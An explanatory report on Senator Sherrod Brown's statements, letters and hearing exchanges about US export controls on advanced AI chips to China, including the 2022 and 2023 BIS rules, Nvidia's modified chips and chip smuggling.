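# Sherrod Brown on semiconductor and AI chip export controls to China

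## What did the chip export rules restrict, and what could Brown do about them?

Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, served in the US Senate from January 2007 to January 2025 and won a seat there again in November 2026. From February 2021 until he left office, he chaired the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The committee has jurisdiction over export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad.

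The Biden administration issued its two main rules on exporting advanced chips to China in October 2022 and October 2023, both while Brown was chair. These chips are used to train and run AI systems, and U.S. officials worried about how China's military would use them. Brown did not write either rule and had no vote on them, but he was better placed than almost any other senator to question the people who wrote them. His few comments, mostly hearing statements, a letter and some exchanges with witnesses, are hard to understand without knowing what the rules did.

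### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of these goods with technical descriptions. A company needs a licence to export a product if it matches an entry on the list and that entry covers the destination. BIS's published policy for most of the chips at issue here is a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal.

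BIS can also restrict exports to particular buyers. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on its Entity List, often even for goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. BIS often refuses to grant these licences.

The controls have to reach beyond the United States because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs them in California but has them made in Taiwan. BIS therefore also claims authority over many foreign-made products whose makers relied on particular US technology, software or equipment.

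The legal basis for the rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to impose a control without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. BIS used that power in October 2022. The first parts of the rule took effect the day it was released, so companies could comment only on restrictions already in force. Some complained about the speed, and BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the October 2023 rule, that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile what they needed.

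### What a committee chair can do

A chair's powers over this process are indirect. The chair decides which hearings the committee holds and can call officials and company executives to testify. After Brown's time, for example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions before the Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 about the smuggling of US chips into China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A chair can also write to the Commerce Department to ask for changes, and the 2018 Act entitles the chair to see licence applications that BIS keeps from the public.

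The Banking Committee also considers the president's nominees for the top jobs at BIS before the full Senate votes on them. Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau when both chip rules came out, had to go through Brown's committee.

The chair can also move bills, and legislation is the only way for Congress to change a control directly. This is slow because a bill has to pass the Senate and the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, and then get the president's signature. BIS can rewrite its rule in the meantime. A different committee, Appropriations, handles BIS's funding.

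Members of Congress can file public comments on a rule, as anyone can, but this gives them no special power over the outcome. After October 2022, one member, whom the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not name, filed a comment passing on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and would hurt American industry. BIS replied in its 2023 rule that it wanted the controls to be "as focused as possible". That rule narrowed some provisions but made the controls considerably wider overall.

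### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule, mainly added new licence requirements for four kinds of activity.

- **Chips.** Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them.
- **Supercomputing.** A licence requirement also covered many less advanced items if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made goods.
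- **Chipmaking equipment.** BIS restricted tools that China could use to make advanced chips of its own. The limits applied to factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a label for the generation of the manufacturing process), as well as advanced memory chips.
- **Work by "US persons".** American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when the goods they handled were not American.

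The last of these, the control on what Americans could do, was the most unusual. Earlier controls of this kind generally applied only if people knew that their work was contributing to a weapons programme or another forbidden use. BIS argued that this test no longer worked in China because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. An engineer servicing a machine in a commercial chip factory may have no way to tell where the chips will end up. BIS therefore required a licence even when the person did not know of any forbidden use.

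The bureau's stated reasons were mostly military. It cited the use of supercomputers and AI in designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, in electronic warfare and in military planning. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Older and weaker chips could still go to China without the new licences, so BIS had to decide which chips needed one.

The rule used two measures to define which chips it restricted. The first was processing performance, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The limit was 4,800. The second was how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave those chips idle while they wait for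 each other's results.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached *both* limits. This turned out to be the weak point.

### How the A800 got through

Nvidia's A100 was one of the standard chips for training AI models in 2022. Nvidia lists it at 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 times 8 is 4,992, which is 4% over the limit. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the other limit, so the rule covered the A100 on both measures.

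Nvidia responded with the A800, a modified chip designed to fall just below an export control threshold. The company cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Other key specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800 still scored 4,992 on processing performance, above the limit, but its link speed was now below the second threshold, so Nvidia could export it to China without a licence under the new chip control.

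The rule counts all of a chip's connections to other chips except memory. The A100 has a separate connection to the rest of the server that adds 64 gigabytes per second. If the A800 kept it, its total would be 464 gigabytes per second, still well below the rule's threshold of 600.

These sales were legal. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. But Chinese companies could now buy a chip that did calculations as fast as the one Washington had just restricted. The slower links hampered training of the largest models, but apparently not enough, since BIS concluded that chips of this kind could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", in a passage quoted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

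### The October 2023 rule

BIS mainly fixed this by dropping the link-speed test. From then on, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, however slow its links were. This included the A800, which had a score of 4,992.

The bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance as low as 1,600 now needed a regular licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Using the 826 square millimetres Nvidia gives for the A100, the A800's density was about 6.04 (4,992 divided by 826), which is above that threshold. But the A800 already exceeded the simpler limit on total processing performance, so it would have been restricted whatever its density.

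BIS added the density test to prevent another workaround, using many smaller chips to do the work of one restricted chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. For example, a company could design a chip with a score of 2,400, half the main limit, and sell customers twice as many. If that chip measured 400 square millimetres, its density would be 6.0 and it would need a regular licence. Density distinguishes a small modern chip from a large old one with the same score. CSET explained that lowering the main limit to 1,600 instead would have restricted gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control.

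The rule created a middle band of chips, between those that needed a regular licence and those that BIS did not restrict. Exporters had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping these chips to China, and BIS could then object. The most powerful gaming chips fell into this band.

In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS was worried about diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer through intermediaries, smuggling or false paperwork. The rule also required licences for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. CSET pointed out at the time that a large gap remained, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them from a cloud provider abroad.

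### The rules since Brown left office

Since January 2025 the government has both loosened and tightened the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, another modified chip designed to fit under the 2023 limits. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, with the United States taking 25%. The H200 has more than three times the processing performance that triggers a licence under the 2023 rule. BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026, but by November Nvidia had stopped shipping, and some 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong after Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved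 AI chips to China* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule addressing the rental gap, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

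### Brown's return to the Senate

Brown had no official part in any of these later decisions. He lost his Ohio seat to the Republican Bernie Moreno in November 2024, by 46.5% to 50.1%, and his term and chairmanship ended on 3 January 2025. On 3 November 2026 he won Ohio's other seat with 50.2% of the vote, beating Jon Husted, the Republican whom Ohio's governor had appointed when JD Vance left the Senate to become vice president. This was a special election to finish Vance's term, so Brown will have to run again in 2028 to keep the seat.

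As of 5 December 2026, Brown was a senator-elect with no committee seats. Husted's term ends on 15 December under state law, and Ohio's secretary of state intends to let it run until then (Marietta Times, *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026). New members can take the oath only when the Senate is in session. Brown expects to wait until 3 January with the other new senators if the Senate finishes for the year before 15 December (*Answering your questions*, 2026).

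Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, is in line to chair it. Brown hopes to rejoin the Agriculture Committee and named no other committee. The first priorities on Brown's list were ending the war in Iran, ending tariffs and fighting corruption, starting with a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. The list did not include chips. Without a seat on Banking, Brown could still sponsor and vote on export control bills, but could not question BIS officials when they testify before the committee.

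## What did Brown say about the rules, and why did he call chips a security matter?

Brown supported export controls in general and wanted the government to do more with them, but he said very little about the chip rules themselves. His main remarks are his opening statements at five Banking Committee hearings between July 2022 and July 2024. He mentioned the chip rules in two of them, in one sentence each.

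No statement by Brown from the time either rule came out has been found, although he may have commented in an interview or a press release. In the five opening statements, he first referred to the rules on 18 January 2024, fifteen months after the October 2022 rule came out and three months after the October 2023 rule.

### What he said at each hearing

Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, testified at the hearing on 14 July 2022, twelve weeks before the first chip rule. The main subject was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In his opening statement, *Export Controls Are Crucial to Weaken Russia* (2022), Brown credited BIS with 12 new rules since the invasion, said that exports to Russia from the countries imposing sanctions had fallen by 60%, and called the results "impressive". He also praised the bureau's ability to target "bad actors" while ordinary Russians could still get medical supplies.

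Brown talked about where companies make chips, not who buys them. He was urging Congress to finish a bill supporting American science and manufacturing. "We invented semiconductor chips," he said. "Now 90 percent of chips are made overseas." Two weeks later, Congress passed a slimmed-down version of the bill, the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States.

Brown's opening statement of 28 February 2023, *Using Economic Tools Will Advance U.S. National Security*, did not mention the October 2022 rule or chips. But according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group for American producers, roughly half of that day's debate was about limits on selling computer hardware to Chinese companies and whether those limits were working, and the rest was about Russia.

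Brown's own remarks on China that day were more general. He said Beijing wanted to dominate advanced technology and supply chains, and that the United States should use its economic tools against behaviour that undermines "our economy", according to the transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2024). His prepared text has "U.S. national security" instead. The change may have been a slip, but Brown tended to treat the economy and national security as the same thing.

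Brown came a little closer to the subject at the next hearing, on 31 May 2023. "We need to safeguard critical technologies from the PRC's military and security apparatus," he said in *We Can Advance U.S. National Security, Economic Security* (2023). He took some credit for the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip rules, but did not mention the rules themselves. He spoke of semiconductors only as something for Americans to make. The only new export control he described was one on personal data, proposed by Senators Ron Wyden and Cynthia Lummis.

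Brown first mentioned the chip rules in January 2024, in *We Need a China Policy for the World We Live In Today*. He said the Biden administration had "imposed country-wide controls that restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors" and to the equipment for making them. Taken alone, the sentence only describes the controls. It appears in a list of the administration's actions, which also included adding hundreds of organisations in China to restricted trade lists and stepping up enforcement.

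Brown listed this work approvingly, though. He then complained that the budget for it was too small and called for stronger legal powers. He probably would not have wanted to strengthen BIS, the agency that wrote the chip rules, if he had thought the rules were a mistake. He did not say whether they were working or whether BIS had drawn the limits in the right place.

Brown came closest to endorsing the rules outright on 25 July 2024, in *We Cannot Allow U.S. Innovations and Investments To Be Used Against Us* (2024), where he listed three recent measures. The government had "expanded controls on semiconductors, equipment, and services" that could help China's chip industry. It had taken steps towards screening American investments that build up China's military. It had also proposed a rule giving it more power to review foreign purchases of property near military bases, such as Wright-Patterson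 in Dayton, Ohio. Brown said "this is the kind of action" that he and many others in both parties had been pressing for. How close that comes to endorsing the chip controls depends on what "this" refers to.

"This" could mean all three measures or just the property rule, but the property rule is more likely. In the next sentence, Brown said he was hearing from Ohio farmers near military installations "who are very concerned about this", and their concern was presumably not chip exports. The Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), also shows that as he spoke, Brown changed the line to "It is the kind of action", directly after describing the property rule. "It" most naturally means one rule.

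Brown clearly endorsed the property rule and may also have been endorsing the chip controls. Better evidence that he supported the controls comes a few lines later, where he described how "we use our export control and investment security policies" to keep American technology from helping China's military. The chip controls were a large part of those policies by then, and Brown spoke as someone who supported them.

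### How he got from factories to national security

Brown's case started with trade, more than twenty years before the chip rules. In 2000, as a House member, he joined Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, in opposing permanent normal trade relations with China. This status gave Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, without an annual review. Brown told the committee in May 2023 that he and Graham had expected companies to move production to China "in search of lower and lower wages", and that this was exactly what happened.

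He said Ohio had lost over 276,000 manufacturing jobs. Trade with China can't account for all of those losses, because the count begins in 1994, when the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect, and China did not join the World Trade Organization until 2001.

Brown's complaint about jobs became one about security because he claimed that companies moved technology along with the work. In July 2022 he said that "when the production moves abroad, the innovation moves with it". He reasoned that people work out how to improve a product while making it. Two years later he said that Washington had not appreciated "how much innovation happens on the production floor". On this view, a company that closes a plant in Ohio and opens one in China is also training a Chinese workforce to develop the next version.

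In January 2024 Brown said China had stolen "much" of its advanced technology from the United States and had got "some of it" through outsourcing, so he seems to have considered theft the bigger problem. He also argued that Chinese industry's profits had paid for the country's military build-up. When he made that point in February 2023, he added the words "direct link" to his prepared text.

The outsourcing story doesn't fit advanced chips well. When American companies stopped making their most advanced chips, the work went mainly to Taiwan and South Korea, not to China. Brown's figure of 90% covers chips made anywhere outside the United States. Depending on Taiwan is also a security problem, since China could attack or blockade the island. That risk is a reason to build factories in Ohio, but it has little to do with what Nvidia sells to Chinese customers.

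Brown linked Chinese companies to the Chinese army through China's policy of military-civil fusion. In February 2023 he said the policy "erases the line" between commercial and military uses, both for finished goods and for the technologies inside them. If he was right, selling to a civilian company gives an American exporter little assurance that the product won't be put to military use. BIS gave much the same reason for limiting what Americans could do in Chinese chip factories.

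In January 2024, Brown said China uses the technology to modernise its armed forces and build "a mass surveillance state". He mentioned the detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang, in western China. The bureau, which wrote the rules, had also cited weapons and surveillance, so it and Brown broadly agreed about the danger.

Brown concluded in July 2024 that "you can't separate the economy and our national security". He believed the decisions that closed factories in Ohio had also strengthened the Chinese military, and he blamed presidents of both parties for letting it happen.

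Brown talked more about bringing factories back than about the chip rules. In July 2022 he said that more than 10,000 jobs in Ohio depended on the bill that led to the CHIPS and Science Act. He also called dependence on countries like China "an unacceptable national security risk". At another hearing that year, according to the U.S. Senate transcript, the committee's chair quoted Secretary of State Antony Blinken's warning that Beijing wanted to "increase other countries' technological dependence" and then exploit it.

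By July 2024 Brown was crediting the CHIPS and Science Act with helping to "reverse that course". He wanted to go further by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government invest in industries that the military relies on. He presented this as a complement to export controls, saying that while the United States restricted what China could get, "we also must bolster our own domestic capabilities".

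### Is outsourcing a reason to stop selling chips?

Brown's complaint about outsourcing, that companies gave away the ability to make things, applies only partly to chip exports. A company that sells China a finished AI chip lets the buyer use the chip, but does not hand over the design files, the factory or the people who know how to run it. Someone angry about lost factories might even want to sell China more chips, since foreign customers help keep a domestic industry in business.

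The outsourcing argument fits the October 2022 rule's limits on chipmaking equipment and on Americans' work in Chinese chip factories much better. BIS wanted those limits to keep China from learning to make advanced chips itself. Brown had been complaining about this sort of transfer since the 1990s, but this time the government was trying to prevent it.

Brown's case for restricting finished chips has to rely on military-civil fusion. A Chinese internet company could buy an AI chip that ends up helping to design missiles, and the harm would come from using the chip, not from copying it. Brown did not explicitly make this argument about chips in his opening statements, but he did say "finished goods" in February 2023, and applying the argument to chips takes only a small inference.

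This argument is too broad, because armies also use trucks, steel and laptops. If military-civil fusion erases the line between civilian and military goods for finished products in general, it is a reason to stop selling China almost anything, and Brown proposed nothing like that. Somebody has to decide which goods matter enough to restrict, and BIS did so by measuring the performance of chips. Brown referred to "sensitive", "critical" and "advanced" technologies but did not offer a test of his own.

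Brown's support for the China controls is also in some tension with what he said about Russia in July 2022, when he admired controls that could distinguish between bad actors and innocent civilians. The chip controls on China mostly don't make that distinction. An exporter needs a licence for a restricted chip whether the Chinese buyer is a weapons laboratory or a video app company. Military-civil fusion could explain why Brown accepted this for China, but he never discussed the difference in these statements.

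Brown also did not address a common objection to the chip controls, that Chinese companies unable to buy American chips will buy Chinese ones instead. Those sales would give China's chipmakers money and experience, both of which Brown thought American companies had already handed over too freely.

### The cost to American companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, released its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October 2022, the same day as the first rule. The association did not oppose the controls. It said it understood the security goal and asked the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way", together with other countries, to "mitigate unintended harm to U.S. innovation".

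The harm would come from lost sales. Designing a new generation of chips is very expensive, and companies pay for it largely with earnings from the current one, so losing Chinese customers leaves less money for research. If companies in other countries can still supply those customers, China gets its chips anyway and the revenue goes to foreign competitors.

Brown's stated condition was almost the same as the chip companies'. In July 2022 he said export control policy should be guided by a principle in the 2018 Act, that national security depends on American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. In February 2023 he said the United States should use its economic tools "while not harming U.S. economic and technological leadership". He also wanted other countries to join in.

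That position is easy to hold when controls don't reduce American companies' sales. Brown did not say how much lost business would be too much, or what he would do if a control hurt both China and Nvidia. His most relevant statement came in January 2024, when he called for better analysis of how these policies affect China, American companies and companies in partner countries. This suggests he did not think the government understood those effects well enough yet.

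At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in July 2024, Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's senior Republican, said a New York Federal Reserve study had found that the Biden administration's export controls on the chip industry led to lower profits, job losses and $130 billion in financial losses, according to the committee's transcript. The $130 billion was a fall in the affected companies' stock market value, not in their sales. Brown thanked Scott and introduced the witnesses.

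Scott's figure was the kind of evidence needed to judge whether the controls met Brown's test, and Brown didn't respond to it in his opening statement. But it doesn't show that the controls failed the test, because a company can lose market value and still make the best chips in the world.

### What he said about AI

Brown talked about semiconductors and "advanced technology" in the five opening statements, but did not mention AI. He did not discuss the computing power needed to train AI models or describe AI as dangerous in itself. He also added nothing about AI when he delivered the February 2023 and July 2024 statements aloud.

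Some witnesses before the Senate Banking Committee linked export controls to AI. In February 2023, minutes after Brown's opening remarks, the former White House official Daleep Singh named AI among the technologies that the United States and its allies were denying to Russia, according to the hearing transcript. In July 2024, Thea Kendler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export licensing, said that the October 2022 and October 2023 rules "aim to impede China's ability to develop artificial intelligence systems" for weapons, cyberattacks and other military and intelligence uses, according to that hearing's transcript. This statement ties the chip rules directly to AI, but it is Kendler's, not Brown's.

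Brown's argument would apply to any technology the Chinese army or police use, including AI. It gives no reason to worry about AI that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, or to limit computing power because of that risk.

During the 2026 campaign, Brown released two advertisements in July about data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, as Parks (2026) reported in *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*. He wanted technology companies to pay for the power their data centres use instead of passing the cost on to households, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026). His argument was about Ohio's electricity bills and did not address chip sales to China.

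## Did Brown ask for tighter controls, and what did he say about Nvidia?

Brown asked for more money for BIS, wider legal powers and more help from allies. He is not known to have asked for stricter limits on the chips themselves. His only known comment on Nvidia chips reaching China was three short sentences in July 2024, and he didn't name the company. He cut off a Republican colleague who was berating a Commerce Department official about smuggling, and said the problem was one reason BIS needed more money.

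### Stricter limits on chips

The most direct way to tighten the chip rules is to lower the performance limits, so that weaker chips need a licence too. BIS did something like this in October 2023, when it closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800. In his opening statements, Brown did not ask for that change beforehand or ask BIS to go further afterward.

Brown did say in his prepared text in January 2024 that "we must upgrade our economic security authorities and resources" (*Statement of Chairman Sherrod Brown*, 2024). But "authorities" here means legal powers, and BIS already had the power to change the chip limits and had just used it.

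Brown closed the July 2024 hearing by asking Thea Kendler of the Commerce Department to work with him on a bill he had just introduced about Chinese internet-connected cars. He made no such request about chips that day.

### More money for enforcement

On 6 February 2024 Brown and three other Democrats on the Banking Committee, Jack Reed, Bob Menendez and Mark Warner, wrote to President Biden. They asked for "a significant increase in funding" for BIS's export control work in the 2025 budget, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Press President to Boost Funding for Export Controls, National Security* (2024). They did not name a sum.

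They mainly argued that BIS had far more work but no more money. They quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who had said the bureau had "the same budget today as it had a decade ago" and twice as many licence requests.

That was a little overstated. Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee in July 2024 that BIS was processing more than 42,000 licences a year, up from just under 26,000 in 2013, according to the transcript. That is an increase of about 60%. She also said the budget had barely kept up with inflation, so it was "the same" in purchasing power, not in dollars. The argument still holds reasonably well with the smaller numbers. BIS had $191 million in both 2023 and 2024, and its enforcement office had only 150 agents.

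The senators wanted BIS to have:

- technology for finding smuggling networks
- experts who could judge which new technologies to control
- more capacity to work with allies
- better analysis of whether controls were working and what side effects they had.

The request for better analysis came partly from witnesses at Brown's hearing the month before. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wanted the Commerce Department to have its own independent analysts so that it was "not just relying on industry input", according to Nextgov's *Enhanced analytics can make tech export controls more effective, experts say*. Companies that sell chips to China have an interest in what the government believes about those sales. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund proposed a national centre for analysing technology competition and suggested using AI to track smugglers.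 She also said the government lacked the tools to predict how a restriction would affect American businesses or China's ability to make its own technology.

The letter also contains the clearest approval of the chip rules with Brown's name on it. The senators listed the controls on supercomputing, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among BIS's "aggressive actions" and said these actions had served national security. In his opening statement three weeks earlier, Brown had only described the controls.

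In his March 2024 budget, Biden requested 17% more for BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is ‘Disturbing,’ Senator Says*. On a budget of $191 million, that is about $32 million. The senators may have had little influence on the request, since the White House was already finalising it when they wrote. Kendler called it "a downpayment" and said BIS needed roughly $100 million for new computer systems alone. BIS was still handling licences on a system from 2006.

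Congress had not settled the 2025 budget when Brown left office in January 2025. According to Legis1, the Trump administration requested an extra $215 million for BIS in 2027, which would bring its total to $450 million. This suggests that BIS had about $235 million a year by 2026, 23% more than in 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement unit was "overburdened" and that he wanted to hire more than 300 enforcement officers.

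### Wider legal powers

Brown had more direct influence over the law than over the budget. In 2022 he and Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, then the committee's senior Republican, led its work on expanding BIS's power to restrict exports to foreign military, intelligence and security services. Congress included the change in that year's defence bill.

This power depends on who the buyer is rather than how fast a chip is, so it could cover American goods and services sold to a police force or a prison that the chip rules don't restrict.

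Congress had given BIS the power it needed, but the bureau was slow to use it. BIS proposed rules under the new law on the morning of the July 2024 hearing, 19 months after Congress passed it, and still had to collect public comments before making them final. A shortage of staff may explain the delay.

Brown also supported outbound investment screening, or government review of American investments abroad. Export controls can block chip shipments to China, but they don't stop American funds from investing in Chinese chip designers.

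Brown held a hearing on screening American investments abroad on 29 September 2022, eight days before the first chip rule. Senators Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had a bill that would make investors notify the government of certain deals and let the president block some of them. Brown said the government did not know how far American investments were helping adversaries catch up in technology, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023). "We cannot let that happen," he said of the risk.

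Toomey questioned the need for a new system to screen investments, pointing out that BIS could already stop an investor from handing over technology, blueprints or technical know-how. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had said the system would catch investments that "circumvent the spirit of export controls". Toomey replied that a "spirit" is hard to define and could expand over time. He wanted to limit screening to direct investments in Chinese organisations working on technology that an American exporter would need a licence to send.

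That limit would have been sensible only if the worry was just about technology crossing the border, because investors also bring money, contacts and management advice, which can help a Chinese company develop a chip it can't buy.

In 2023, 91 senators voted for a Casey–Cornyn amendment to monitor these investments, but the House blocked it. Brown complained about this in January 2024 and promised to look for a way to get the amendment into law that year, but he did not succeed. A Treasury programme covering semiconductors, quantum technology and AI took effect on 2 January 2025, the day before his term ended. Congress wrote outbound investment screening into law in December 2025, when both Brown and Casey were out of office.

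Brown could also have taken up the cloud rental gap. Answering Raphael Warnock of Georgia at the July 2024 hearing, Kendler said BIS would benefit from more authority over remote access to data centres. Brown did not follow up on this at the hearing.

### Help from allies

Kendler told the July 2024 hearing that imposing controls without allies was like "damming half the river".

At the hearing in February 2023, after another witness praised the sanctions on Russia, Brown asked Kevin Wolf to "take the other side a little bit". Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. Brown asked about the limits of the existing export control regimes, which are groups of countries that agree on which goods to control, and whether the response to the invasion of Ukraine had created an opening for a new one.

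According to the Senate Banking Committee transcript, Wolf said governments had set up the current system in the 1990s to deal with weapons and the goods used to make them. It wasn't designed for commercial technology that also helps a rival's military, and many allies lack the legal powers to control such goods on their own. Every member of a regime also has a veto, and Russia, which belonged to three of the four, was apparently using its veto to block changes.

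Wolf wanted the United States to lead in creating a new regime, partly because shared controls would put American companies on a more equal footing with foreign competitors. That reason fits Brown's concern about harming American industry, but Brown thanked him and turned to another witness without endorsing the plan. In January 2024 Brown called for faster efforts "to persuade other countries to join us", again without saying how.

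Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, pushed harder in July 2024. He asked when the United States would use its authority over foreign-made goods containing American technology to pressure allies over chipmaking machines, and he mentioned the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Kendler called this "a heavy measure" and offered to discuss it later. Brown had talked about persuasion and gave no sign in the hearing of wanting to go as far as Van Hollen.

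### The Nvidia exchange

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote to Raimondo on 8 July 2024 about Chinese buyers getting around the chip controls. He asked for an update by 8 August, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Presses Commerce to Address China's Evasion of Chip Controls* (2024). On 25 July he raised the matter at Brown's hearing.

Kennedy first questioned Paul Rosen, a Treasury official who dealt with investment and kept saying that export controls were Kendler's job. So Kennedy asked Kendler why the government was allowing China to buy advanced Nvidia chips. She replied that the rules did restrict those chips.

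Kennedy said The Wall Street Journal had found at least 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers online. Some offered whole eight-chip servers for about $300,000. He cited a median estimate from the Center for a New American Security that 12,500 chips had already reached China, and said the buyers included elite universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Kendler would not discuss the specific report. She said BIS would put sellers like these on its Entity List and investigate them. "But you haven't done it yet," Kennedy said. He asked several times whether she had known about the distributors before that morning, and she never answered yes or no. She offered to put him in touch with the enforcement team. He asked whether she ever talked to them, and she said she did.

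Some of this was unfair to Kendler, who ran licensing. Her colleague Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement, did not testify that day. But Kennedy had raised the problem with her department more than two weeks earlier.

As Kennedy was repeating his question, Brown stepped in and told him he had made his point. "I share your concerns," Brown said. "I think this is one reason why BIS needs more funds."

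Brown let Kennedy add a comment. "I don't think they need more money," Kennedy said. He thought the bureau needed people who talked to each other, knew how to use the internet and read the newspaper. Brown started to reply, but Kennedy kept talking. Brown then called on the next senator.

The whole exchange was about the diversion of chips the government had already restricted. Brown agreed that this was a problem, which suggests that he wanted the existing limits enforced. He was not saying that the limits were too loose or that Nvidia should stop designing chips to fit under them.

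### Would more money have stopped the smuggling?

Kennedy had a good point. Reporters had found the distributors, and BIS could have found them too without a bigger budget. It also had the power to restrict them.

But adding a dealer to the Entity List takes more work than finding one online, because several departments review each proposed addition. A listed dealer can also start again under a new company name. BIS was already using the list, and the Biden administration had added more than 300 Chinese organisations and individuals to it by July 2024.

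Later cases show why investigators matter. The *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing* cites a 2025 case in which US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals. In March 2026 prosecutors announced a much larger case against three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. According to a Senate Banking Committee (2026) press release, the three allegedly conspired to use shell companies and foreign front companies to send China about $510 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips.

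At Kennedy's price of $300,000 per server, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers containing 13,600 chips. Newer servers cost more, so the real number is probably lower. Still, this one alleged scheme may have been about as large as the whole estimate Kennedy read out in 2024. Investigators have to trace payments and shipments to break up such a scheme, so Brown's case for funding looks stronger here than it did for dealers advertising openly online.

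More recent complaints support Kennedy's view of BIS. Lawmakers in July 2026 were frustrated that additions to the Entity List had stalled, according to Legis1, even though BIS had more money than in 2024. A letter to the bureau that month, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited press reports of dysfunction and low morale. Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had "had every opportunity" to close a loophole that she feared would help companies like Huawei divert AI chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). These complaints show that a larger budget doesn't guarantee that BIS will use its powers, but they don't prove that Kennedy was right about the bureau in 2024, under a different president.

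Brown was probably right that BIS needed more money, but this did not answer Kennedy's question about why the distributors were still in business. As chair, he could have asked Kendler himself or called Axelrod to testify. He addressed his spoken questions that day to the other three witnesses. He may have raised the matter in his written questions to Kendler, which the text version of the official transcript omits.

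### Modified chips and the 2026 Nvidia scandal

A bigger enforcement budget would have done little about modified chips, because Nvidia could sell them legally unless BIS changed the rule. Better technical staff might have spotted the weakness sooner. Brown asked for more expertise in his letter, but he did not mention the A800 there or in his opening statements, nor the H800, a similarly modified version of Nvidia's more powerful H100.

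Brown also has no known statement about the H20 or the H200, which the Trump administration cleared for sale to China while he was out of office. Democratic senators criticised the H20 reversal in a July 2025 letter released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). Reed and Warren joined a statement on the H200 that December, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Shaheen, Coons, National Security Democrats Statement* (2025). Warner and Reed had both signed Brown's funding letter, but we can't infer Brown's view of either chip from that.

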